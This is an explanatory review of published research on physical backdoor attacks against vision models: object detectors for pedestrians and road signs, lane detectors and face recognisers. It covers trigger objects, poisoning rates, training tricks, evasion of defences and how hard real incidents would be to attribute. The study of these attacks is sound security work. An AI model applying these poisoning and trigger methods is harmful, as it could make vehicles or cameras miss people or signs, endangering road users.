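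With Faster R-CNN, poisoning alone succeeded in only 14% of frames on average. Two videos of the car park entrance raised that average with rates of 89% and 81%, while the other 14 videos averaged about 4%. Ma and colleagues blame the low success rate on the region proposal network's random sampling of reference boxes, which seldom selects the unlabelled wearer from the rest of the background.

They therefore took control of the training and added a loss term that makes the network's internal features for the wearer more like its features for the same picture with a grey block over the wearer. They also labelled the reference boxes that closely matched the wearer as background, which gave the network many more training examples with that label. The average success rate rose to 94%.

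The researchers' conclusion that poisoning alone doesn't work on two-stage detectors is too general. Chan and colleagues made the same type of detector miss at least 55% of people without changing the loss, though they poisoned 20% of the images and used pasted triggers. The T-shirt result shows that a small amount of poisoned data isn't enough for this detector, at least with ordinary training settings.

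Ma and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives when a user downloads a backdoored CenterNet model and trains it further to recognize elephants and stop signs. The average success rate fell from 99% to 79%. In the four videos shot within about 2 metres, the shirt still worked in every frame, but in the others the rate fell to between 53% and 95%. Testing only at close range could therefore suggest that the further training had no effect on the backdoor.

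*Dangerous Cloak* also compares the shirt with adversarial patches from earlier papers. A patch on cardboard hid the person holding it 19% of the time indoors and 17% outdoors, and a patch printed on a T-shirt hid the wearer 64% of the time indoors and 47% outdoors. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that those tests used different footage and an older detector, so the size of the gap isn't meaningful.

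### Training for distance, blur and rain

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), Qian, Ji and colleagues tried to get the same robustness without photographing the trigger in many places. They pasted a picture of a face onto people in COCO images and removed those people's labels. Their first change to the usual method was to scale the picture to each person's bounding box, so a distant person got a small trigger.

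In tests on YOLOv5 with pasted triggers, the scaled trigger hid 86% of the people, while triggers of a fixed size hid between 31% and 50%, depending on the size. In both cases, 10% of the labels were poisoned.

The second change requires the attacker to control the training. A program computes the distortion of the trigger that best restores the correct detection. The detector then trains on the distorted trigger until it misses the person despite the distortion, and the two steps repeat. The next table gives the success rate in per cent for pasted triggers with and without this extra training.

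| Change to the image | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 81 |
| Strongest random noise | 48 | 67 |
| Moderate motion blur | 76 | 81 |
| Strong motion blur | 21 | 34 |
| Heaviest rain | 69 | 76 |
| Colour saturation cut to a fifth | 25 | 45 |
| Colour saturation raised by a fifth | 16 | 38 |

Rain weakens the attack only slightly because the drops hide only a small part of the trigger. Strong blur and altered colours weaken it much more, even with the extra training. Qian and colleagues use saturation as a rough stand-in for light, but real sunlight also creates shadows and glare.

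They then dressed computer-generated people in a shirt with the face on it and placed them in artificial streets and rooms, where they could set each condition exactly. The improved backdoor hid 100% of the people at 2 metres, 83% at 7 and 79% at 12. A simpler backdoor hid 92%, 17% and 13% at the same distances. The improved backdoor coped less well with viewing angle, hiding only 29% of the people when they were turned 60 degrees away. All these rates are multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from 24 pictures.

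Finally, they printed the face on a real T-shirt and filmed nine videos in a corridor and on a roof, in sunshine and rain. The improved backdoor hid the wearer in 36% to 78% of frames, averaging 60%. The simpler one hid the wearer in 3% to 22%. A clean YOLOv5 missed the person in 0.6% to 5% of frames. This control makes the results easier to trust than those of the basketball trial, although they are less impressive.

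The drop from 81% with pasted triggers to 60% on video also indicates roughly how much a benchmark can overstate a physical attack. The two T-shirt studies can't be compared directly, but the most obvious explanation for their different success rates is the training data. Ma and colleagues photographed the shirt they later tested, whereas Qian and colleagues pasted a flat picture and tried to anticipate how a camera would change its appearance.

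Infrared cameras record heat instead of visible colour, so a blue shirt with a bear may look like any other shirt in their images. According to Ma and colleagues, Yin and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on thermal detectors in 2024, poisoning around 20% of the training images. Their paper, *Physical Backdoor*, calls the attack temperature-based. A trigger of this kind remains visible to the camera in the dark, but it has to be warmer or colder than its surroundings and may fade on a hot day or as it cools.

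### Relations between objects as triggers

A trigger can also be an arrangement of ordinary objects. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) chose a person under an umbrella, which they defined by the positions of the two bounding boxes. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges must lie within the umbrella's width. A person who carries a closed umbrella at their side doesn't meet these conditions.

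The attacker changes only labels, because the training data already contains suitable pictures. A program searched the 118,287 COCO training images and found 1,779, or 1.5%, with at least one such pair. To make the detector miss the person, the researchers deleted the person's label. In another version, they relabelled the person as a stop sign. They then trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the data with mostly standard settings.

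The test used nine phone videos with about 17,000 frames. In six of the videos, the person stayed under the umbrella while the light, distance and angle changed. On average, YOLOv3 missed the person in 99.7% of frames and YOLOv8 in 98.8%. In a video with distances of up to 17 metres, the rates were still 98.3% and 96.4%.

Zhao and colleagues credit the geometry, which they expect to be more stable than colours or patterns. This is plausible for changes in viewing angle, because both an open umbrella and the arrangement look much the same from every side. The attack therefore also worked from behind, where the bear on the T-shirt would have been out of sight.

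The long range may simply be due to the umbrella's size. At 17 metres, an umbrella 1 metre wide spans about 27 pixels in the example camera, more than the basketball at 5 metres. The study doesn't compare the umbrella with another trigger of the same apparent size, so it can't show how much the arrangement itself contributes.

In the other three videos, the person moved the umbrella in and out of position, and the team also swapped the person or the umbrella. The detectors missed the person in about 95% to 96% of the frames that met the conditions. When the umbrella was in view but out of position, they usually still detected the person. This is good evidence that the detectors had learned the arrangement and weren't just reacting to umbrellas.

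The internal scores are consistent with this. YOLOv3 makes predictions on several grids, and on a coarse one the score for "person" dropped where the person stood under the umbrella. The score didn't drop on a finer grid. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each cell in the finer grid depends on a patch of the image too small to include both the person and the umbrella.

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses overlap between objects as the trigger. In one example, the detector misses a pedestrian whose box overlaps a car's box by more than a set IoU. Unlike the umbrella attack, this attack requires control of the training. The attacker adds a loss term that makes the detector score the trigger object above the victim, and the victim above any class that the attacker wants to appear instead.

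Huo and colleagues say that NMS then suppresses the pedestrian. In the street frame, NMS compared boxes only within a class, so a car's box couldn't have removed a pedestrian's. Their explanation requires either NMS that compares boxes of different classes or a pedestrian score that would fall below the threshold anyway.

Across four recent YOLO models, the attack made 82% to 88% of the targeted objects disappear on COCO benchmark images and 95% to 97% on VOC. The supplement to *Phantom* also shows outdoor scenes with real cars and pedestrians. In one scene the detector misses a pedestrian, and in another it labels a pedestrian as a pizza. The supplement gives no success rates for these scenes, so they show that the effect can occur outdoors but not how often.

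Huo and colleagues describe the outdoor disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances, yet they list sensitivity to the trigger's size and location as a limitation. A hypothetical example shows how this sensitivity can arise. A pedestrian's box of 40 by 100 pixels that lies within a car's box of 200 by 100 has an IoU of 4,000/20,000 = 0.20. If the car turns to face the camera, shrinking its box to 100 by 100, the IoU doubles to 0.40, although the pedestrian hasn't moved. With a limit of 0.3, only the second view would activate the backdoor. The attack also doesn't work on DETR, which has no NMS.

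Both studies change one or two objects at a time. Neither tests a relation that floods the whole image with false boxes or makes the detector miss every object in it.

### Activation without an attacker

The more ordinary the trigger, the more likely someone will set it off by accident, with no attacker present. Anyone can buy the blue T-shirt. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wears it and a car passes 2,000 pedestrians a day, the car will encounter the trigger about once every five days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars will encounter it about 200 times a day.

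Ma and colleagues also tested whether objects that resemble the trigger activate the backdoor. They filmed people in three other blue T-shirts, none with the bear, and the detector missed the wearers in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. The 0.42% may be ordinary mistakes, since the clean YOLOv5 in the tests by Qian and colleagues missed people at similar or higher rates, but the 14.5% is harder to explain that way.

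Ma and colleagues think the cause is the choice of training examples. The training data included correctly labelled people in black and yellow shirts, and the detector learned to ignore other colours as well, including some that weren't in the data. The data had no blue shirts with other patterns, and they expect that adding some would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. An attacker who wants a precise trigger therefore has to collect lookalikes as well as the object itself.

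Zhao and colleagues measured how often the umbrella backdoor activated when a person and an umbrella were both in view but in the wrong arrangement. The person disappeared in an average of 0.5% of these frames with YOLOv3 and 1.6% with YOLOv8. The relabelling version was less precise, and in one video YOLOv8 labelled the person a stop sign in 11% of the frames that didn't meet the trigger conditions. Most of the errors came from arrangements that only just missed the conditions.

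These figures cover near misses. They exclude the much more common case of someone holding an umbrella overhead in the rain, which the study counts as a correct activation. On a rainy day, a detector with this backdoor would miss many pedestrians. Pedestrians and cars also overlap in normal traffic, though the required IoU would rule out many of these cases.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using a rare natural object as the trigger, which would reduce accidental activations, but their own example, a basketball, isn't rare. They report no test with other balls or with orange objects of a similar shape. COCO has a class for sports balls, so some of the clean training photographs probably show basketballs. Unless the team removed those photographs, the normal loss would train the detector to work properly on them, which is the opposite of what the backdoor is meant to do.

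An attacker who can only change labels cannot use a rare trigger. Zhao and colleagues found that their attack became reliable only when at least 0.9% of the training images contained the trigger arrangement. An arrangement that common in the training data will usually be common in front of the camera too.

A trigger as ordinary as an umbrella will also be common in the buyer's test data. If people under umbrellas appear as often in COCO's 5,000 validation images as in the training images, about 75 of the validation images contain the trigger. The backdoors lowered mAP at an IoU of 0.5 by at most 0.9 points on this set, because "person" is only one of 80 classes and most people in the images have no umbrella. A tester who scored the people under umbrellas separately would probably notice the failure immediately.

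## Trials on roads and from the air

A detector in a moving car has only a few seconds to detect a road sign, and for most of that time a sticker on the sign takes up very little of the image. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied whether backdoors work under these conditions. They attacked several detector designs, both for finding traffic signs from a car and for finding vehicles from a drone.

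Doan and colleagues' test set contains 44 videos with over 32,000 frames. For the signs, they mounted a phone on a dashboard and filmed from 10 to 60 metres away while driving past at 30 to 80 km/h. The trigger was a Post-it note or a flower sticker. For the vehicles, they flew a drone about 20 metres above moving cars that had a sticker on top. Some scenes were in direct sun and others in shade. Some videos contain no trigger, so researchers can also measure how often a detector fails without one. The basketball trial lacked this control.

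The signs are a hard test because the trigger is small. A Post-it note is usually 7.6 centimetres wide. If a camera has a 70-degree field of view and its image is scaled down to 1,280 pixels across, the note would be about 7 pixels wide at 10 metres and 1 pixel wide at 60. From far away, the note is too small to trigger the backdoor, so a car may read the sign correctly until it gets closer.

Doan and colleagues found that the usual way of planting a backdoor, pasting a digital trigger into training images, does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world. They developed another method, MORPHING, which they call "remarkably successful" with physical triggers. They report that it works even when the poisoned training images have correct labels or contain invisible triggers.

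In one set of their demonstration videos, the trigger makes the detector report eight kinds of sign, including stop signs, as a 110 km/h speed limit, and cars as motorcycles. In another, it makes the detector miss six kinds of sign. All of these attacks are local, so they don't test overload or blindness.

### How MORPHING adds triggers

Because one training image can hold many objects, MORPHING adds extra ones with the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues describe dividing an image into a grid and inserting these objects into some of the empty cells. The objects come from a separate collection that includes pictures of physical triggers. The poisoning rate is the probability that an empty cell receives an extra object.

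If a 16-cell grid has real objects in two cells and the poisoning rate is 25%, the attacker adds an average of 3.5 triggered objects to the image. If real objects fill 14 cells, the average drops to 0.5.

Dunnett and colleagues object that the method assumes scenes have enough free space and requires the attacker to collect and maintain the set of extra objects. The first objection is a real limitation on crowded city streets. The second is less convincing, since photographing a sticker on some signs takes little effort, and in the T-shirt trials 50 extra photographs made the attack much more reliable. Their own attack requires control of the victim's training, which is usually much harder to get than photographs.

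### A second test on the same signs

Dunnett and colleagues used the physical sign images from this dataset to compare MORPHING with other attacks, including their own. They trained detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a large collection of street photographs, and used a blue square as the trigger to match the Post-it note. They tested each detector on new Mapillary images with the square pasted on and on images of signs with a real Post-it note on them.

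The next table gives the percentage of signs that disappeared, first with the pasted trigger and then with the real one. Each figure is an average over three arrangements, with the trigger high on the sign, low on it, or in both places.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-size boxes | 62 → 15 | 4 → 1 | 28 → 27 | 65 → 38 |
| Deleted boxes | 59 → 15 | 4 → 1 | 94 → 70 | 65 → 36 |
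| MORPHING | 13 → 15 | 13 → 8 | 64 → 55 | 54 → 51 |
| BadDet+ | 94 → 60 | 95 → 62 | 98 → 85 | 93 → 66 |

BadDet+, which adds a penalty to the training loss, hides the most signs on every detector. Its success rate is 13 to 34 percentage points lower with a real trigger than with a pasted square, so tests with pasted squares overestimate how well it works on a road. The success rate of deleting boxes from the training data falls even further on FCOS, from 59% to 15%.

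MORPHING's success rate hardly changes between pasted and real triggers, as it should, since the attack uses pictures of physical triggers, but in this test the rate was low with both. MORPHING also lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points of mAP on DINO and 15 on YOLOv5. A buyer would be more likely to notice these losses than the 6 and 4 points lost with BadDet+.

These modest results conflict with the success that Doan and colleagues report for their method, MORPHING. Dunnett and colleagues had to adapt MORPHING to hide signs of any class, and they used the same trigger size rules as for BadDet+. Either change could have weakened the attack. Raising its poisoning rate made little difference. The re-run is useful evidence, but it comes from a team proposing a rival attack, and it can't settle how well MORPHING works with the settings its developers would choose.

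The drop from pasted to real triggers has more than one possible cause, because the two sets of images also show different signs and were taken with different cameras. Pasting the square onto clean frames from the dashboard videos would isolate the effect of the real note.

The results also have no separate row for a clean detector, so some of the disappearances could be ordinary misses. This hardly matters for Faster R-CNN, because two of its backdoored versions still found more than 99% of the signs with a real note on them, so these signs must be easy for it to detect. On YOLOv5, the lowest disappearance rate in any test with real notes was 20%, so ordinary misses could make up a larger share.

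Training with the trigger at random places on the sign raised BadDet+'s success rate with real notes from 60% to 62% on FCOS, from 62% to 63% on Faster R-CNN and from 66% to 69% on YOLOv5, but lowered it from 85% to 77% on DINO. With pasted triggers, random placement lowered the rate on all four detectors, by between 5 and 10 points. An attacker who chose the training method by its benchmark score would therefore have picked the less effective one for real notes on three detectors.

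### Wrong labels survive the road better

With real triggers, attacks that relabel a sign worked better than attacks that hide it. In each cell of the following table, the first figure is the percentage of signs with a real note to which the detector gave the attacker's label, and the second is the percentage for which it still reported the correct class.

| Detector | Relabelled data only | MORPHING | BadDet+ |
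|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 80 / 81 | 77 / 83 | 85 / 44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94 / 99 | 76 / 84 | 90 / 27 |
| DINO | 80 / 22 | 42 / 34 | 82 / 19 |
| YOLOv5 | 82 / 22 | 74 / 30 | 68 / 31 |

The attack in the first column is ordinary data poisoning with a pasted square. It made all four detectors put the wrong label on at least 80% of the signs, which is hard to reconcile with the general conclusion that pasted triggers fail in the real world. On YOLOv5 it did better than BadDet+. Duplicate detections may explain part of the disagreement, as on COCO, because FCOS and Faster R-CNN also gave most of the signs their correct label.

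A car that acts on whichever label has the higher score might stop in one frame and accelerate in the next. DINO and YOLOv5 usually did not output the correct label at all, so the poisoned data alone is a more serious threat for these detectors.

As on COCO, how effective poisoned data is at hiding signs depends on the detector. Anyone assessing a system therefore has to know which detector it uses before ruling out an attacker who can only poison data.

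### Ultraviolet ink, heat and lidar

A Post-it note affects every passing car, including those the attacker is not targeting, and it stays behind as evidence. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with fluorescent ink that is invisible in ordinary light. The attacker paints the sign in advance, then makes the ink glow by shining an ultraviolet lamp at it from a distance. The trigger disappears when the lamp goes off. Controlling the trigger with a lamp also avoids the accidental activations that an umbrella or a T-shirt would cause.

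The trigger is a glowing red heart in the upper half of the sign. Yuan and colleagues chose it after scoring graffiti on real signs for complexity, colour, placement and similar features, so that it would pass for vandalism. They photographed it in different daylight, from different distances and at different lamp strengths, then used a program to generate the intermediate stages between pairs of photographs.

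The heart has to fit on signs of any shape, and triangular signs have the least room for it. For a sign whose bounding box has width w and height h, the largest square that fits at the chosen height has sides of hw/(4h + 2w). If the width and height are equal, each side is a sixth of the sign's width, or 12.5 centimetres on a 75-centimetre sign. This square is much larger than a Post-it note and covers about 2.8% of the sign's bounding box.

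The training data supports three attacks. In the first, the attacker removes the sign's label so that the detector learns to miss the sign. In the second, the attacker relabels signs with the heart as "STOP". In the third, the attacker labels a blank white sign with the heart on it as "STOP", so that the detector reports a stop sign where there is none. Yuan and colleagues report that the attacks work in the physical world, both on detectors and on vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about an image.

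The attacker needs control of the training, access to the sign beforehand and a lamp pointed at it as the victim approaches. Daylight is probably the main obstacle, because the glow has to stand out on a sign in full sun. Someone with access to the sign could also cover it up, so the ink has an advantage only if the sign must still look normal to people or the attacker wants to choose when the attack happens.

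Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, tested an attack that uses temperature as the trigger on thermal detectors at a traffic intersection and in a car park. They report success rates of up to 98.38%, almost the same as their best result on benchmark images (98.21%), but typical rates could be lower.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of a picture. Paint and stickers affect it less than they affect a camera, but it records how strongly a surface reflects the laser. An object made of a suitable material can therefore serve as a trigger, and so can ordinary objects that add a recognizable group of points. Researchers have planted backdoors in both lidar detectors and detectors that combine lidar with camera images, so adding lidar doesn't by itself remove the risk.

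### A backdoor that steered a vehicle off the road

Counting failed frames doesn't show how a vehicle would behave. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used a backdoored model to detect lane edges for two small unmanned vehicles as they drove. When the trigger was in view, a vehicle crossed the lane and hit a bush at the roadside.

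Han and colleagues used two traffic cones close together in the next lane as the trigger, one upright and the other on its side. They found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets, so normal roadworks should rarely activate the backdoor. The attacker doesn't control the training or choose the model, but inserts the cones into some training images and changes the labelled edge of the lane so that it bends the wrong way. On a public dataset, poisoning less than 3% of the images gave the attack a success rate of about 96%.

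A person checking the data could notice wrong lane labels, so Han and colleagues also developed a version of the attack with correct labels. It exploits the step in which the training software shrinks each image. Shrinking gives some original pixels much more influence on the result than others, and the attacker changes mainly those. A person who opens the full-size picture sees a road bending right, without cones, and a label that matches. After shrinking, the picture the network receives shows a road bending left, with cones, but the label still bends right.

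This attack depends on the method the software uses to shrink images. Of the 21 open-source lane models the team examined, 12 used bilinear interpolation and 8 used bicubic interpolation, so an attacker could guess the right method fairly often.

The collision shows that a backdoor in a camera model can affect the steering of a real vehicle, though one crash isn't enough to estimate a crash rate. A lane detector also affects steering more directly than an object detector, because its output is the path the vehicle should follow. An object detector's errors, such as a missed pedestrian or a false car, first pass through tracking and planning software that may correct them.

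### From a failed frame to a failed vehicle

An attack's success rate doesn't show how well a tracker can make up for missed detections, because that also depends on how the misses are spread over time. Suppose a tracker keeps an object for 30 frames, or one second of video, after its last detection, and a trigger hides a pedestrian in 60 of 100 frames, a success rate of 60%. If the detector repeatedly misses the pedestrian for three frames and finds them in the next two, the tracker never loses them. If all 60 misses come in a row, the tracker drops the pedestrian after the first 30, and the software has no record of anyone there for the other 30.

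On a road, misses will tend to occur in consecutive frames, because the trigger's size and angle change gradually. A study of frame-level failures would therefore be more informative if it also reported the longest run of misses. The tracker also cannot follow a pedestrian the detector has never found, which could happen with BLINDING when the trigger comes into view before the pedestrian.

The faster a car is moving, the less a short-range trigger can do. At 50 km/h, a car braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, even if the brakes act immediately. The basketball trial covered distances only up to 5 metres, which a car at this speed travels in 0.36 seconds, or 11 frames. To stop before reaching a pedestrian beside the ball, the car would have to start braking about 14 metres away, where the ball would be about 8 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image.

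The trial therefore provides little evidence about a car at city speed and is more relevant to slow robots and fixed cameras. A delivery robot moving at walking pace takes about 3.6 seconds to cover 5 metres, enough for over 100 frames, and a ball in front of a surveillance camera could stay in view for hours.

Hiding a road sign is difficult because the camera records it many times. A car driving at 80 km/h takes 2.25 seconds to get from 60 metres to 10 metres from the sign, and its camera records about 68 frames. An attack that hides the sign in 60% of them leaves 27 in which the detector finds it. Software that needs only a few detections to accept a sign would still react, particularly if the detector finds the sign in the early frames because the sticker is too small to see from that distance.

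Overload can cause harm by delaying the car's reaction. YOLOv5 needed 137.5 milliseconds per image under SPONGE on the RTX 3090, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.9 metres in that time, which is tolerable in many situations. But if the software processes every frame in order and falls a second behind, the car travels another 14 metres before it can react, which is as long as its braking distance.

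Whether a car brakes for false objects depends on where its software places them. SPONGE produces small boxes, which a system that estimates distance from size would treat as distant objects. In the 640-pixel example image, a "pedestrian" 10 pixels tall would appear to be about 78 metres away. A tracker that waits for several detections in the same place would also ignore boxes that jump around. Overload may therefore cause fewer sudden stops than the number of boxes suggests, but this needs testing on a vehicle.

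Other sensors help against both false detections and missed objects only if the software handles conflicting readings well. If it brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, the lidar can make up for objects the camera misses, but the camera's false detections can still stop the car. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, it ignores the camera's false detections but also any pedestrian the camera misses. A designer could instead weigh the sensors differently in each situation.

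A second sensor, such as lidar, is also a weaker check if one network processes both signals. Whoever trains that network can train it to ignore an object despite the lidar points, so a single backdoor can defeat both sensors. Independent detectors from different suppliers would make the attack harder.

The camera trial of *Detector Collapse* counted successful frames, so it did not measure how often SPONGE or BLINDING would cause collisions or unnecessary stops. An end-to-end test would run the backdoored detector with the vehicle's tracker, other sensors and planning software on a closed track, and compare the results with those of a clean detector on the same course. The lane-detection trial shows that researchers can do this kind of test safely with small vehicles. A test of overload would also have to use the vehicle's own computer, because the delay depends heavily on the hardware.

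### Why real incidents would be hard to recognize

Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these trials, so none of the failures is a real incident. A lack of documented incidents would be only weak evidence that nobody has used such a backdoor. Clean detectors also miss people, so an investigator could easily mistake an attack for an ordinary error. After a crash, the log would show a pedestrian in the image with no box around them, and a trigger such as a ball at the kerb would attract little attention.

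To identify a backdoor, an investigator needs the recorded frames and the exact version of the model. They could then edit the ball out of the frames and run the detector again. If the pedestrian reappears in the output, the ball contributed to the failure. Repeating the test with other objects of the same size, and with a detector that someone else trained, would help rule out an ordinary weakness. Many systems don't store enough video for this, and a supplier may have replaced the model since the crash.

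If investigators recognize one in every 100 failures caused by backdoors, and failures happen independently, an empty record would be fairly good evidence against thousands of such failures but not against a few dozen. With 300 failures, investigators would expect to recognize three and would have about a 5% chance of recognizing none. The one in 100 is only an assumption, and if the true share is lower, an empty record would be even weaker evidence.

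Attackers might also decide that a backdoor isn't worth the effort. They have to get their model or data into a product and then bring the trigger to the right place, and the trigger may not work at driving speed. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign instead. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants many systems to fail in the same way, or who needs a camera to miss one particular person while still detecting everyone else.

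## How the attack differs on image classifiers

Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, such as a digit or a person's name. Many attacks on detectors are adapted from attacks on classifiers, so people often judge the risk to detectors by results from classifiers.

### BadNets: one pixel and one Post-it note

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first attacked a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a 28-by-28-pixel image, which is always dark in the clean images. They copied some of the training images, gave each copy the bright pixel and a wrong label, added the copies to the training set, and retrained the network.

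For each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the triggered test images, and its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version of the attack, the trigger made the network output the next digit up for more than 99% of images.

The trigger pixel covers only 1/784 of the image, so a trigger can be small. But the pixel was always in the same place with the same brightness, and nothing else made that corner bright. A real object in front of a camera appears in different places and under different lighting, and other things in the scene can look like it.

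The second experiment trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 8,612 images of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Later papers often wrongly describe this network as a classifier. The researchers pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower onto stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. They scaled each trigger so that it was about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The table gives the results in per cent.

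| Trigger | Clean signs correct, all classes | Clean speed-limit signs correct | Triggered stop signs reported as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Overall accuracy barely changes, but accuracy on speed-limit signs drops by 12 points with the bomb trigger. A buyer who tested each class separately would be more likely to notice the drop.

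For a real-world test, the team stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that the attack can work outdoors, but not how often. The paper doesn't report whether the detector drew a second box with the correct label, as Faster R-CNN often did when Dunnett and colleagues tested the same kind of attack.

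The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the final layers to recognize Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 61.6% of signs with the trigger correctly, compared with 70.2% for a network that never had a backdoor. The researchers also found three groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. Multiplying the input weights of these neurons by 20 before the retraining reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

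### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested real objects much more thoroughly. They took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, with and without seven objects that served as triggers. They labelled the photographs with a trigger as another person, the target, and trained three face-recognition networks on data that was 25% mislabelled photographs. The table shows how often, in per cent, the networks mistook a person with the trigger for the target.

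| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 |

The rate for clean networks is about 10%, presumably because one in ten of the people photographed is the target. In a separate test with phone videos, the bandana worked 95% of the time.

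Wenger and colleagues attribute the weak results for earrings to their position at the edge of the face, a region to which the networks give little weight. With VGG16, digitally moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised their success rate from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%.

Wenger and colleagues' conclusion that triggers fail off the face is too strong. On DenseNet, sunglasses at the neck worked 100% of the time and the bandana 95%. But accuracy on clean photographs dropped to 82% and 64%, respectively, so a buyer would probably reject these networks. They also found that networks trained with off-face triggers often mistake people without the trigger for the target, which may inflate the success rates.

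Similar objects also set off the backdoors by accident, as other blue T-shirts did with a detector. The researchers photographed the volunteers with 26 other accessories, and more than half activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more precise, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. But this precision depended on three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs. Without them in the data, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

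### Four defences that failed on faces

Wenger and colleagues also tested four defences against the six triggers that worked well. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small change to the image that makes the network put any input in the same class. It flagged 60% of the networks with the dots backdoor, 30% with white tape, 10% with sunglasses and none with the other three triggers.

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering search the training data for images that cause unusual activity inside the network. Spectral Signatures found only 41% to 45% of the poisoned images, and removing them before retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2%. Activation Clustering found 41% to 54% of the poisoned images but wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones, so it was worse than picking images at random.

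STRIP tests images while the classifier is in use. It blends each one with other images and checks whether the label stays the same, as it should if a trigger determines the label. It caught 11% to 41% of the images with a trigger. Sunglasses fade when STRIP blends two faces, while the bright digital patterns it was designed to detect remain visible.

Methods that look for unusual neuron activity have trouble detecting real accessories used as triggers, because these activate many of the same neurons as an ordinary face. The correlation between the activity for clean and triggered images ranged from 0.33 to 0.86. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) instead proposes testing common face accessories to find the trigger. This is more practical for faces than for street scenes, where almost any object could be the trigger.

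### Attacks with correct labels

A photograph of one person in sunglasses labelled with another person's name can reveal the attack. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by keeping all the labels correct and leaving the trigger out of the poisoned images. Its attack slightly changes the pixels in 5% or 10% of the target person's photographs, altering each colour value by at most about 8 or 16 levels out of 255.

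The most successful method, gradient matching, first computes how training would change the network's parameters if photographs of the attacker in sunglasses were labelled with the target's name. It then adjusts the pixels in the target's own photographs until training on them would change the parameters in nearly the same direction. To do this, it minimizes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they are at right angles. Ordinary training on these correctly labelled photographs then teaches the network to identify the attacker in sunglasses as the target.

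The researchers tried this with sunglasses on people and with a tennis ball next to cats, which was meant to make the classifier mistake the cats for another animal. The table gives the range of success rates, in per cent, across five pairs of people or animals.

| Largest pixel change | Share of target images altered | Sunglasses on faces | Tennis ball with cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 5% | 0–97 | 2–8 |
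| 8 levels | 10% | 0–98 | 7–30 |
| 16 levels | 5% | 85–99 | 5–13 |
| 16 levels | 10% | 98–100 | 10–36 |

Dao, Le and colleagues suggest that sunglasses work better than a ball as a trigger because they cover the eyes, which a network needs to recognize a face, while a ball leaves the cat visible. If so, a trigger's size and position can matter a great deal even for a classifier. The two experiments also used different networks and data, so other causes are possible.

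Even with sunglasses, the 8-level attack worked reliably for only one pair of people. The target in that pair may have worn similar glasses in the clean photographs. The network mistook the attacker in sunglasses for this target 26% of the time even without poisoned images.

*Narcissus* (Zeng et al., 2023) requires changing less than 0.5% of the target class's images and reportedly works with a physical trigger. But its trigger is a conspicuous computed pattern, and Dao, Le and colleagues say the paper describes the physical test in too little detail to judge it.

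An attacker can also change the place where a system collects its data instead of altering the dataset. In *Bait and Switch* (2020), the attacker put billboards near traffic lights in a driving simulator while a traffic-light classifier was learning from the camera images. The classifier's normal accuracy was 99%. It later fell to 60% with billboards at 18 of the 37 lights and to 35% with billboards at all 37, even though the billboards had moved relative to the lights since training.

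### One label or a list of boxes

A face classifier for ten people calculates a score for each person and returns the name with the highest score. With a backdoor, the classifier may return a different name, but it still returns only one. An object detector returns any number of labeled boxes, so a backdoor can add false boxes or remove, move or relabel real ones.

An image classifier gives each image one label, so an attack that makes it label a picture of Alice as "Bob" also removes the correct label. A detector may still give the correct label in a second box, so the same success rate is weaker evidence that the attack removed the correct label.

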